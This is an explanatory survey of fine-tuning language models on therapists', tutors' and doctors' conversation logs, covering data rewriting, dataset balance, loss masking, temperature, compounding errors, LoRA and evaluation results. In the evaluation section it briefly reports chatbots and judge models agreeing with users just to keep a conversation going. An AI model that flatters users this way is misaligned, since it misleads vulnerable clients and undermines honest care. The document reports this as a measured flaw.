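For the next version of AMIE, Google had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the transcripts to reduce the noise. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions given to Gemini.

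Gemini first outlined each visit, listing in rough order what the doctor asked, what the patient revealed, and any diagnoses or next steps. The outline already changed the setting from a clinic to a text chat, so the doctor could no longer examine the patient, though the patient might mention a physical finding or check for one at home. Gemini then wrote a new conversation from the transcript and the outline. From that conversation, it listed whatever the doctor seemed to have known beforehand. Google included this list in the model's instructions during fine-tuning.

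In a follow-up visit, a doctor might begin by asking how the new blood pressure tablets are working. If nothing in the input mentions tablets, the model learns to bring up facts that nobody has given it. The list prevents this by adding the tablets to the input. But Gemini can recover only the background that surfaces in the conversation. If a doctor avoids a drug because of an old kidney test and never mentions the test, Gemini can't recover that reason. Gemini can also guess wrong, and Palepu and colleagues call the added background "fictive".

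The rewriting changes much more than the noise. Palepu and colleagues asked for a doctor who was "a lot more empathetic", with longer and better structured replies, and for patients who wrote short messages without medical jargon. The rewritten doctor's tone is therefore largely Gemini's. The real doctors contribute mostly their choice of questions and their conclusions, and Gemini was allowed to combine several questions into one message. The rewriting also removes patients who ramble or who know a great deal about their own illness.

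Removing physical examinations may do more damage. Suppose a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen, finds a tender spot and suspects appendicitis. If Gemini deletes the examination, the doctor appears to reach the diagnosis from talk alone, and a model trained on many such visits could learn to be confident too early. Gemini can instead have the patient report the tender spot, but then patients seem to volunteer findings that a doctor had to search for.

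Gemini also had to work anything other people said into the two remaining speakers' lines. If a daughter mentions that her father has stopped eating, the father in the rewritten version may report it himself, even if he never noticed. Each rewritten visit had to end with the doctor explaining the next steps or telling the patient that nothing needed to change. Palepu and colleagues also told Gemini to preserve the clinical details, but these two instructions conflict where the real doctor gave no clear plan. In those cases, Gemini may have supplied medical advice that no clinician gave.

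All this comes from reading the instructions, which don't show how often Gemini distorted a visit. Clinicians could estimate that by comparing a sample of rewritten visits with the originals.

A university team, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), condensed its transcripts far more drastically for *MentalChat16K*. The team started with 378 transcripts of sessions in which coaches supported people caring for someone in palliative or hospice care. To keep private material off commercial platforms, they ran a small model, Mistral 7B, locally. It summarised each page of transcript as one question from the caregiver and one answer from the coach. After dropping very short pairs, the team had 6,338 left, or about 17 per session.

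The answers average more than 230 words, while the therapists in Wang and colleagues' transcripts, who also talked with family caregivers, averaged 14 words a turn. A model fine-tuned on the condensed pairs might learn what the coaches advised, but it can't learn how they held a conversation, because condensing removed the back-and-forth.

### How much data is enough

AMIE trained on 89,027 visits. Polygence has more than 100,000 hours of tutoring, and Slingshot AI used more than 900,000 hours of transcripts for its therapy chatbot, Ash. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how much data fine-tuning requires.

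Polygence's figure is the size of its archive, but the company leaves out projects in which the tutor changed, so TeachLM presumably trained on less. Slingshot AI used its corpus, which ranges from psychodynamic therapy to motivational interviewing, in a separate stage from supervised fine-tuning. Hull and colleagues report that the company also did supervised fine-tuning on therapy conversations and adjusted the model using clinicians' annotations and other human feedback. By September 2026 it had collected about 15,500 human annotations. The 900,000 hours are therefore a poor guide to how many example replies the fine-tuning stage needs.

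The amount of text in an hour also varies widely. A Polygence session of just under an hour has roughly 7,000 words, going by the average number and length of turns. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,654 online maths sessions that total more than 4,000 hours but contain only 1.8 million tokens, or about 450 an hour. Students and tutors on that platform can type and draw on a shared whiteboard, so much of the work is probably missing from the text.

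A simple change of tone needs only a small fraction of this data. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, used LoRA to make a very small Llama model answer factual questions in a conversational way. Another model wrote the training questions and answers from Wikipedia articles and then simplified the answers. A reply counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease test, which gives higher scores for shorter words and sentences. With only 100 examples, more than 90% of replies passed in most of the set-ups they tried, and going beyond 1,000 added little. Prompting the original model for the same tone worked much less well. An automatic comparison showed no sign that the content of the answers had got worse.

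The experiment tested tone only in a narrow sense. Each example was one synthetic question with one answer, so the results cannot show whether training on 100 conversations would teach a model when to ask a question, wait or hold back.

The result fits a 2023 argument by Zhou and colleagues that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its first training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use. They had fine-tuned a large model, LIMA ("less is more for alignment"), on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. LIMA is now several generations old, and it was a general assistant that was not trained on practitioner logs. Later results support the argument for simple habits but support it less for harder ones. When Polygence fine-tuned its tutors, the length of their turns and the number of questions settled early, but learning to find out about a student's background took significantly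 longer. This difference in training time is only indirect evidence about the number of examples needed.

Rare cases require a different calculation. A therapist's manner is present in every reply, so 100 conversations contain thousands of examples of it, but few conversations involve a suicidal client or a dangerous drug interaction. In Hull and colleagues' study of the chatbot Ash, safety software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, about 1%, as possible crises. The rate in therapists' logs may well differ, because these clients were talking to a chatbot and the researchers had screened out people with active suicidal thoughts. At 1%, a random 1,000 sessions would include about ten crises, and those ten might have little in common.

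A large archive is useful here mainly because developers can search it for rare cases. At the same rate, a developer would need about 100,000 sessions to find 1,000 crises, and could then train on those together with a modest number of ordinary sessions. An archive can't include cases its practitioners never saw, which is why Google used simulation for uncommon diseases.

### When 1,000 dialogues beat 8,000

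More of the same data can make a model worse. *Format Inertia* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied pre-consultation, in which an assistant asks patients about their symptoms before they see a doctor. Forty licensed doctors produced about 8,000 dialogues by interviewing a language model that played the patient.

Each of the assistant's questions must be in Korean, end politely, follow a fixed layout, offer two to five possible answers and avoid certain words. A program checked whether the questions followed these rules, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each one would draw out new information for a diagnosis. Two medical experts assessed 240 samples by the same criterion, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

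Lim and colleagues fine-tuned models on three versions of the data. The first had all 8,000 dialogues, and the second had 1,000 with the same mix of lengths. The third was balanced by length, with 111 dialogues of each length from 4 to 12 exchanges, or 999 in total. An exchange is one question and its answer. Each model then interviewed 100 simulated patients.

| Model | Training dialogues | Questions that met every format rule | Questions judged useful |
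| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | None | 36.1% | 87.2% |
| | 1,000 unbalanced | 96.0% | 82.4% |
| | 8,000 unbalanced | 96.6% | 81.1% |
| | 999 balanced | 96.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion weights) | None | 36.3% | 78.3% |
| | 1,000 unbalanced | 92.2% | 74.6% |
| | 8,000 unbalanced | 91.4% | 73.7% |
| | 999 balanced | 92.7% | 81.2% |

Models learned the format from all the datasets. But training on either unbalanced dataset left the questions less useful than before fine-tuning, and the model trained on eight times as much data did slightly worse. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared unbalanced and balanced training on larger versions of Gemma. In the version with 27 billion weights, the share of useful questions was 88.4% before fine-tuning, 85.3% after unbalanced training and 90.1% after balanced training.

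The balanced models lead the originals by only two or three points, which could be chance. They lead the models trained on 8,000 dialogues by about eight points, which is less likely to be chance.

Nearly 70% of the 8,000 dialogues ended within six exchanges, and only 111 reached twelve. As an interview went on, models trained on this mix produced questions increasingly similar to their earlier ones in both wording and meaning, while the original model did not. Useless questions were also most common at the points in an interview that were rarest in the training data. Lim and colleagues call this *format inertia*. In a long interview, the model repeats a familiar, correctly formatted question that the patient has already answered.

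They attribute it to the model's limited exposure to long dialogues. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 8,000 dialogues include all 999 of the balanced ones. The full set has more dialogues of ten or more exchanges than the balanced set (536 against 333), but they make up a smaller share of it. If each question is one training example, questions from the ninth exchange onwards make up about 4% of the full set and 14% of the balanced set. Most of the training examples in the full set therefore come from the opening of an interview, where it makes sense to ask when the pain began.

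Lim and colleagues point out that longer dialogues tend to involve patients who need more complex history-taking, so balancing by length also gave the model harder cases. With the same settings, the models trained on 8,000 dialogues went through about eight times as many updates, which may have moved them further from the original model's good behavior as well as its bad behavior.

The study supports only part of LIMA's claim. A small dataset beat a large one, but the team chose the 999 dialogues at random within each length, and the same 40 doctors supplied the dialogues left out. The improvement came from the dataset's balance, without hand-picking for quality.

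Lim and colleagues also saw the problem in VDoc, a South Korean pre-consultation service. One patient with complex symptoms went through 15 exchanges, more than any dialogue in the training data. After the eighth, the model began repeating questions about when the symptoms started and where the pain was, though the patient had already answered them fully. The researchers tested only medical interviews. A support company whose archive is mostly two-minute password resets has a similar imbalance, but it would have to test whether its own model also repeats questions.

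### Corpora that researchers can obtain

The corpora behind TeachLM and Ash are private, and Google used AMIE's under licence. Researchers without such access have a few smaller options.

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the therapy transcripts published by Alexander Street, which supplies counselling material to academics. Professional transcribers produced them from the original recordings. The table compares this corpus with two others.

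| Corpus | Practitioner material | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander Street, as Chen and colleagues selected it | 1,610 one-to-one therapy sessions with 243,407 turns | Licence for research, education and other non-commercial use |
| MentalChat16K | 6,338 question-and-answer pairs condensed from 378 coaching sessions | Public download, together with 9,775 synthetic pairs |
| Million Tutoring Moves, first release | 4,654 maths tutoring sessions with 274,121 utterances | Open to researchers, educators and developers, subject to access controls |

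The Alexander Street sessions are the closest of these to ordinary therapy talk, but Chen and colleagues' 1,610 sessions come from only 37 clients, an average of more than 40 each. A model could learn a lot about those 37 people but little about anyone else. Splitting the sessions at random into training and test sets would put the same clients in both and make the model look better than it is. Chen and colleagues used the transcripts to study therapy and did not train a model on them. The non-commercial licence would be an obstacle for a company building a product.

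MentalChat16K is easier to get but covers few kinds of people. Of the 421 caregivers who filled in a background survey, 415 were women, and about 88% of those women were white.

The most ambitious open project is the National Tutoring Observatory, which researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon run with funding from the US National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. According to Perczel and colleagues, the observatory aims to collect and release one million teacher-student interactions. In May 2026 it published the first instalment of Million Tutoring Moves, which Kizilcec and colleagues call the largest public dataset of tutoring interactions so far. Older datasets tend to be smaller or less authentic. CIMA, for example, consists of scripted role play by crowdworkers.

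The observatory's first release has fewer than 5,000 sessions but more than 250,000 utterances, so how close it is to a million depends on what it counts. All the sessions come from UPchieve, a non-profit that gives free online help to low-income students in US middle and high schools, and they cover 15 maths courses from sixth grade to calculus. The observatory replaces identifying details with plausible substitutes so that the sentences still read naturally. It plans to add other subjects, small groups and in-person tutoring, along with audio, video and whiteboard activity.

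For now, anyone fine-tuning on the release has only the transcripts, which vary in length. Half the sessions have 40 utterances or fewer, but a minority of long ones raises the average to 59. A developer who trains on all the sessions without checking the balance could have the same problem as Lim and colleagues.

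## What the training objective makes the model learn

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words practitioners used.

### The loss and the mask

Write one conversation as a sequence of tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t \, \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

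$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. The loss mask, $m_t$, is 1 if the practitioner produced the token and 0 if the client did. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes each term zero or positive. A practitioner's token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of conversations and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss.

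The client's words stay in the input, where they help predict the practitioner's reply, but the mask excludes them from the loss. Without it, the model would also learn to produce the next message of an anxious patient or a confused student. The mask works only if the speaker labels are correct. The split between input and target is simpler in single exchanges. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (Tsai and Chen, 2025) uses the patient's question only as input and sums the loss over the tokens of the doctor's reply.

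The loss is a sum over tokens, so a practitioner who writes 100-word replies contributes about five times as many terms per reply as one who writes 20-word replies. Developers can reduce this effect by averaging the loss within each reply before combining the replies.

### Why the model learns a mixture

Suppose the logs contain many versions of the same moment, in which a client says that things have been getting worse. Seventy per cent of the practitioners reassure the client, and 30% ask about risk, for example whether the client has thought about suicide. If the model gives asking a probability of $q$, its average loss at this moment is

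$$-0.7\,\log(1-q) - 0.3\,\log q$$

This comes to 0.76 when $q$ is 0.1 and 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.3, the share of practitioners who asked. A model that ruled out asking would have an infinite loss, because 30% of the examples would be impossible under it. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the whole spread of replies, including the rare ones, rather than settle on the best.

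*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a model minimises its loss by reproducing the average of all the experts' behaviour. It assumes that every expert contributes equally in every situation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and weights each expert by how often they appear in each kind of situation. A therapist who handled most of a platform's late-night crises but few other conversations would therefore dominate the model's behaviour in those crises and barely affect it elsewhere, regardless of how well she handled them.

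Ordinary fine-tuning ignores who supplied each example. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore absorbs the errors of unreliable contributors, although the paper studied text labelling rather than conversations. Developers can change how much each example counts in the loss, which a later section covers.

The mixture of practitioners the model imitates also shifts during a conversation. If the earlier replies are brisk and clinical, the next one probably came from a similar practitioner, and a model can use this to predict it. Zhang and colleagues' chess models, for example, developed internal representations that reflected who was playing. Once a model is in use, the earlier replies are its own, so its first replies could affect which practitioners it imitates for the rest of the session.

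In practice, fine-tuning does not reach this ideal. With little data or few updates, the fine-tuned model's behavior falls somewhere between that of the practitioners and that of the general model.

### Temperature and minority habits

After training, a developer can still change how often the model asks about risk by adjusting a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. A temperature of $T$ raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to one.

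At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the model generates the question about risk 30% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities to 0.49 and 0.09, so the model generates the question 0.09/0.58 of the time, or about 15.5%. If it always outputs the most likely reply, it never generates the question. An engineer who lowers the temperature to avoid odd replies could therefore remove a safety question that nearly a third of the practitioners asked.

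This arithmetic treats each reply as a single choice, but a model picks one token at a time. Suppose the reassuring replies open with seven different words, each used in 10% of all replies, while the remaining 30% ask about risk and all open with "Have". "Have" is then the most likely first token, and a model that always takes the most likely token will begin the question every time. At a temperature of 0.5, it will do so about 56% of the time. Developers therefore can't predict how a lower temperature will affect a habit just from the share of practitioners who have it. They have to sample replies from the model and count how often the habit appears.

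### When a model does better than its teachers

Sharpening helps when the majority is right. The table returns to the simple case of two possible replies and reverses the shares.

| Setting | Model asks, if 30% of practitioners ask | Model asks, if 70% of practitioners ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Always the likeliest reply | Never | Always |

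In the right-hand column, the sharpened model asks more often than its average teacher. Whether it also asks more often than its best teacher depends on how the lapses are distributed among the practitioners. If seven practitioners in ten always ask and three never do, the model only matches the seven. If all ten ask 70% of the time and forget on different occasions, a model that always asks is more reliable than any of them.

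Zhang and colleagues call this second result *transcendence*, and in 2024 they demonstrated it in chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the first model, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it raised it by more than five points. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their set-up, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of those players' expected scores.

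A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel out.

Abreu and colleagues later tested the idea with invented facts. They simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and made random errors on the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were right only 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' accuracy.

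Practitioners probably make many of the same mistakes rather than random, independent ones, because they learn from the same courses, follow the same scripts and work under the same time pressure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem among language models. Fifteen models voting on legal questions got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On questions that models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Lowering the temperature favors the most likely response, much as a vote favors the most common answer, so it would make a shared error more frequent.

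A model can also surpass its sources without a vote if most of what is said about each subject comes from people who understand it. Abreu and colleagues found that this works even when each expert knows only a small part of the whole. A hospital that refers patients to specialists would produce logs like that, but a support centre that gives each caller to the next free agent would not.

### Harmless wording and dangerous omissions

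The loss does not account for the consequences of an error. Suppose a therapist replied, "That sounds exhausting. Have you had any thoughts of ending your life?" The model gives "exhausting" a probability of 5%, because "hard" is more common there. After the first sentence, it also gives "Have" a probability of 5%, because most replies in the logs stop at that point. Each word adds 3.0 to the loss. Saying "hard" instead of "exhausting" would be harmless, but the low probability of "Have" means the model would omit the question about 19 times in 20. Raising either probability to 50% would lower the loss by 2.3.

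Important decisions also make up a small part of the total. Once the words "Have you had any thoughts" are in the input, the rest of the question is easy to predict, so the decision to ask may rest on one token among dozens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of other researchers' results, cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. Models' performance on long-context tasks very closely tracked how well they predicted those tokens (a correlation of about -0.96 with a measure of prediction error) and had almost no relation to how well they predicted the other 91%. Those tasks were not therapy or tutoring, but a developer in those fields who watches only the average loss could also be misled, since it might fall steadily because the model is getting better at greetings and punctuation.

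If the therapist in the log forgot to ask about risk, any probability the model assigns to asking raises the loss, so training reduces that probability.

### How errors compound

During training, the earlier turns always come from the log, so they show a client responding to a human practitioner. Once the model is in use, the client responds to the model instead, and the model's own replies take the place of the practitioner's replies in the history. Suppose a tutoring model gives away an answer on its fourth turn, which the human tutors rarely did, and the student stops trying and waits for the next answer. The logs contain few examples of this situation, so the model is more likely to make another mistake on its fifth turn.

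Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how much worse than the expert the learner can do. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, and each of $T$ steps has a cost between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon$ higher than the expert's. The limit grows with the square of $T$ because there are $T$ chances to go wrong and, in the worst case, one departure spoils all the remaining steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost does grow this fast in some problems.

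A model with a 2% chance of going astray on each of its 30 turns, independent of earlier turns, stays on course throughout with probability $0.98^{30}$, or 54.5%, so it goes astray at least once in about 45% of conversations. It spends an average of 7.7 turns off course if it never recovers, and 0.6 if each slip affects only its own turn. The quadratic bound allows for up to 18 because it covers the worst case.

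Recovery therefore makes a large difference. Ross and colleagues give a milder bound, $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a therapist could always limit the damage from a clumsy reply to three bad turns, the extra loss in the example would be at most 1.8 bad turns. But $\varepsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in conversations that the learner steered itself, which a developer can't measure from an archive of practitioners' conversations.

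Plain imitation fares better in later theory, under certain conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the logarithmic loss that language models use. They assumed that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, that the model can represent the expert exactly, and that the same weights serve every step. Under these assumptions, the quadratic penalty disappears. The loss in performance does not depend on the conversation's length if the whole conversation earns one score within a fixed range, and it grows only in proportion to length if every turn earns its own score.

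Practitioners do not meet the first condition, since the same therapist may reassure a client one day and ask about risk the next. Foster and colleagues show that for experts who vary like this, the number of conversations needed can again grow with the square of conversation length when every turn counts. The second condition fails when a practitioner relied on information missing from the log.

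Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask how much data a learner needs to match an expert who has good judgement but sometimes lapses, without copying the lapses. With fixed logs, the amount grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a 10% chance of a lapse on each of 30 steps, the relevant factor in their formula is about 29, and for a 20% chance it is more than 1,200. One explanation is that even at the lower rate, only 4% of 30-step conversations would have no lapses, so the logs contain few examples of what the expert does after a long run of good decisions. Sampling at a low temperature can't supply those examples. The data requirement grows far more slowly if the same imperfect expert comments on the learner's own attempts, but a finished archive doesn't contain such comments.

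### Whether language models recover

Language models write coherent documents of many pages, which Arbuzov and colleagues explain by arguing that few tokens are critical and that later text often corrects earlier text. They are answering some critics who apply the same error rate to every token, so that a 1% rate would leave only 37% of 100-token passages correct and almost no long ones. A general model's training before any fine-tuning also includes many conversations that go wrong and recover. Clients can help correct errors too, by saying "that's not what I meant".

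In tests, however, models have not reliably recovered from mistakes. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on complete instructions and on conversations that gradually revealed what the user wanted. The models performed 39% worse on average in the conversations, and those that made a mistake did not recover.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed that errors in a model's earlier replies can make its later ones less accurate. They had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the earlier replies. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the later turns were, even in larger models. However, accuracy stayed stable in a group of Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that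 reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to simply continue a pattern. Fine-tuning on practitioner logs could undo some of that, because the logs contain replies without the reasoning behind them, though the experiment did not test this.

The effect is less consistent in tests that include newer models. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised the average final score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with complete instructions, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome, but most replacements made no difference. A few replies seem to cause much of the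 harm. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but often succeed when someone shows them where the error is. A distressed client may go quiet rather than point out an error that a confident customer might mention.

Most of these tasks had a checkable answer, and Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed in their replays. In therapy or tutoring, a bad reply also changes what the client says next, so the tests may understate how much an error affects the rest of the conversation. The 45% in the worked example is the chance of at least one departure. The share of conversations that end badly also depends on how often the model recovers, which a developer can learn only from conversations in which the model wrote the replies.

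### What LoRA changes in the weights

Developers face these problems whether they update all of a model's weights or use LoRA, because both methods use the same loss. LoRA only limits how the weights can change.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix, $W$, turns a list of numbers representing the text so far, $x$, into another list, $Wx$. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the output becomes

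$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them back to full size. The developer chooses $r$, called the rank, and $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the addition. A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This saves a lot of memory because training stores extra information for every weight it updates.

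$B$ normally starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. Training then adjusts $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss on the practitioners' tokens. At a rank of 8, the addition can respond to only eight independent patterns in a matrix's input and change the output in only eight independent directions. That can be enough to change the model's tone, as in Marquardt and Brule's experiment, or to teach it a bad habit, since small changes across dozens of layers can add up to a large change in behaviour.

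After training, the developer can add the product to $W$, so the model runs as fast as before. Alternatively, the developer can store the small matrices separately and load a different pair for each use, in which case removing them restores the original model exactly.

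## What has been measured after fine-tuning

A lower loss means that a model predicts practitioners' words better, but it doesn't show whether the model helps clients, so researchers have also tested fine-tuned models in other ways. Some check whether the model's replies resemble a practitioner's, for example in length. Others have people or another model rate the replies. A few follow clients to see whether they learned more or felt better.

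A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a judge can rate a reply highly even if it teaches the student nothing. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models, most of which involved no training specific to tutoring. It found that 87.5% of the studies evaluated teaching quality, but only 38.6% measured a later result, such as what the student learned or whether the student finished the task. It also cites an experiment by Schmucker and colleagues in which students were more engaged with an AI tutor than with reading but did not learn significantly more in the short term.

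### How closely TeachLM resembles a tutor

The most detailed figures on resemblance come from Polygence. Perczel and colleagues chose six measures, partly in response to complaints from PolyPilot's users, and calculated their values for human tutors from 80,000 hours of tutoring. They then fine-tuned two general models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Measure | Human tutors | General models | Effect of fine-tuning |
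| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% | Roughly doubled |
| Tutor's words per turn | 72 | Mostly 150–300 | Fell towards the human value |
| Questions per turn that contains any | About 1.5 | Mostly 3–4 | Settled between 1 and 2 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | Mostly 30–80 | Rose by about half |
| Share of known facts about the student that the tutor uncovers | Set at 100% | Mostly 40–45% | Rose, but stayed far from 100% |
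| Checks coding skills before a coding project | Almost always | Mostly 50–80% of the time | Rose |

The team listed what each student had revealed in the original sessions and counted how much of that list the model drew out. The 100% in the fifth row represents the full list, not a score that a tutor achieved on this test. A different human tutor would also have missed some items, because no two conversations go the same way.

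The last two measures improved much more slowly than the other four, probably because a tutor may ask about coding experience only once in a project, while every turn in the logs is an example of how long a turn should be.

In these tests, the tutor model talked to simulated students rather than real ones. Polygence simulated them by fine-tuning another general model on the students' side of its transcripts. Each training transcript had a project number in its prompt, so the team could reuse a number to make the model talk like a particular student. The team picked ten students and ran ten conversations with each, so every result in the last column is based on about 100 conversations with the same ten simulated students.

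A prompted general model is much worse at simulating a student: it took long turns and asked many questions. Polygence checked that its simulated student talked roughly as much as real students did with GPT-4. But a fine-tuned tutor behaves differently from GPT-4, and real students might respond to it differently from the simulated student.

Perczel and colleagues call the measures proxies for good teaching and concede that a prompt could produce high scores on any of them. Two of the six also overlap heavily, because shorter tutor turns raise the student's share of the words. Real students wrote about 25 words a turn with GPT-4. At that length, the student's share is 10% when the tutor writes 225 words a turn and about 26% when it writes 72. Much of the rise in student talk could therefore come from the tutor model writing less.

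Some evidence suggests that student talk matters in itself. In a large randomised trial on Polygence's platform, more student talk was associated with greater academic confidence and satisfaction. Those students had human tutors, though, and a model can raise the student's share of the words by giving curt replies.

Polygence's staff also tried the fine-tuned tutor while pretending to be students. They found it less wordy, more likely to ask open questions and better at exploring a student's background before teaching. However, the team had built simulated students partly because it found that people like its own staff impersonated real students poorly.

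### What judges think of the replies

In August 2026, Reed and Clarke reported that fine-tuning had moved SonderMind's companion, Sonder, measurably towards the behaviour of human clinicians. SonderMind used a general model as the judge. Sonder did more guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions that help clients reach their own conclusions, and its pacing improved. It also used a wider range of techniques and was less willing to agree with a user just to keep the conversation going.

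The company publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large these changes were. The judge read Sonder's conversations with simulated users, whose profiles were the same for each version of the model. That makes the comparison fairer, but a general model that agrees too readily, as in Reed and Clarke's example of the narcissist, may also fail to mark down replies that do the same.

For *MentalChat16K*, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models in three ways: on the pairs condensed from coaching sessions, on synthetic pairs that GPT-3.5 wrote, and on both. Each version answered 200 questions taken from Reddit and a mental health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro scored the answers on seven qualities, including active listening and safety, but their scores disagreed. A postdoc and three master's students also ranked the answers to a sample of the questions.

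The human judges gave the version trained on coaching sessions a better average rank than the original for six of the seven models. But for six of the seven, they ranked the version trained on synthetic pairs higher still.

Much of the improvement over the original models may have little to do with coaching. The team used a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained as an assistant. After training on the coaching pairs, its active listening score from GPT-4 Turbo rose from 2.3 to 7.2 out of 10, but almost any collection of helpful answers might have raised it.

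The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct, the model that had condensed the transcripts, on the coaching pairs. GPT-4 Turbo scored the fine-tuned model lower than the original on all seven qualities, while Gemini Pro scored it slightly higher on all seven. The human judges also preferred the fine-tuned model. A developer who used only one of the two judge models could have confidently concluded that training on the sessions helped or that it did harm, depending on which one they chose.

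In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked learners instead. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to produce the teacher's next turn, using 260 real English lessons that two teachers had given to 13 learners by text chat. They then used reinforcement learning, with a judge model rewarding replies that made a suitable teaching move and did not give away too much.

Fifty other learners each had a short conversation with four tutor models without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the original model 5.15 on average and the trained one 5.54. Ratings for encouragement rose most, by 0.58, and those for support in correcting one's own mistakes rose least, by 0.20. Two much larger general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, scored 5.47 and 5.45, too close to the trained model's score to show which of the three is best.

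This comparison is better than most, but it cannot show what the lessons alone contributed, because learners rated the model only after it had been trained both on the lessons and with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues added reinforcement learning because imitation might copy teachers' brevity and acknowledgements without the decisions behind them. On 78 test situations, a judge model found that the trained tutor gave too much help 2.6% of the time, down from 34.6%. This drop is weak evidence about the effect of imitation, because the reinforcement learning specifically penalised giving too much help.

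Company staff, academics and learners judged the fine-tuned models above. Learners can tell whether a tutor is encouraging, but they may not know whether a hint came too soon, which an experienced teacher would judge better. A stronger test would be to fine-tune one general model on real logs and ask practitioners to compare its replies with the original's, without knowing which is which. Such tests are very rare. Google has compared AMIE with physicians, but AMIE also learned from simulated consultations.

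### Whether Ash's users got better

A study of Slingshot AI's therapy chatbot, Ash, provides more direct evidence about clients. Hull and colleagues followed 299 US adults who responded to adverts on Meta's platforms and had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The main programme lasted six weeks, and participants could keep using Ash afterwards. They filled in standard questionnaires on which lower scores are better.

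| | Start | 10 weeks | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants with scores | 299 | 159 | 185 |
| Average depression score (0–27) | 15.5 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Effect size for depression | | 0.93 | 0.98 |
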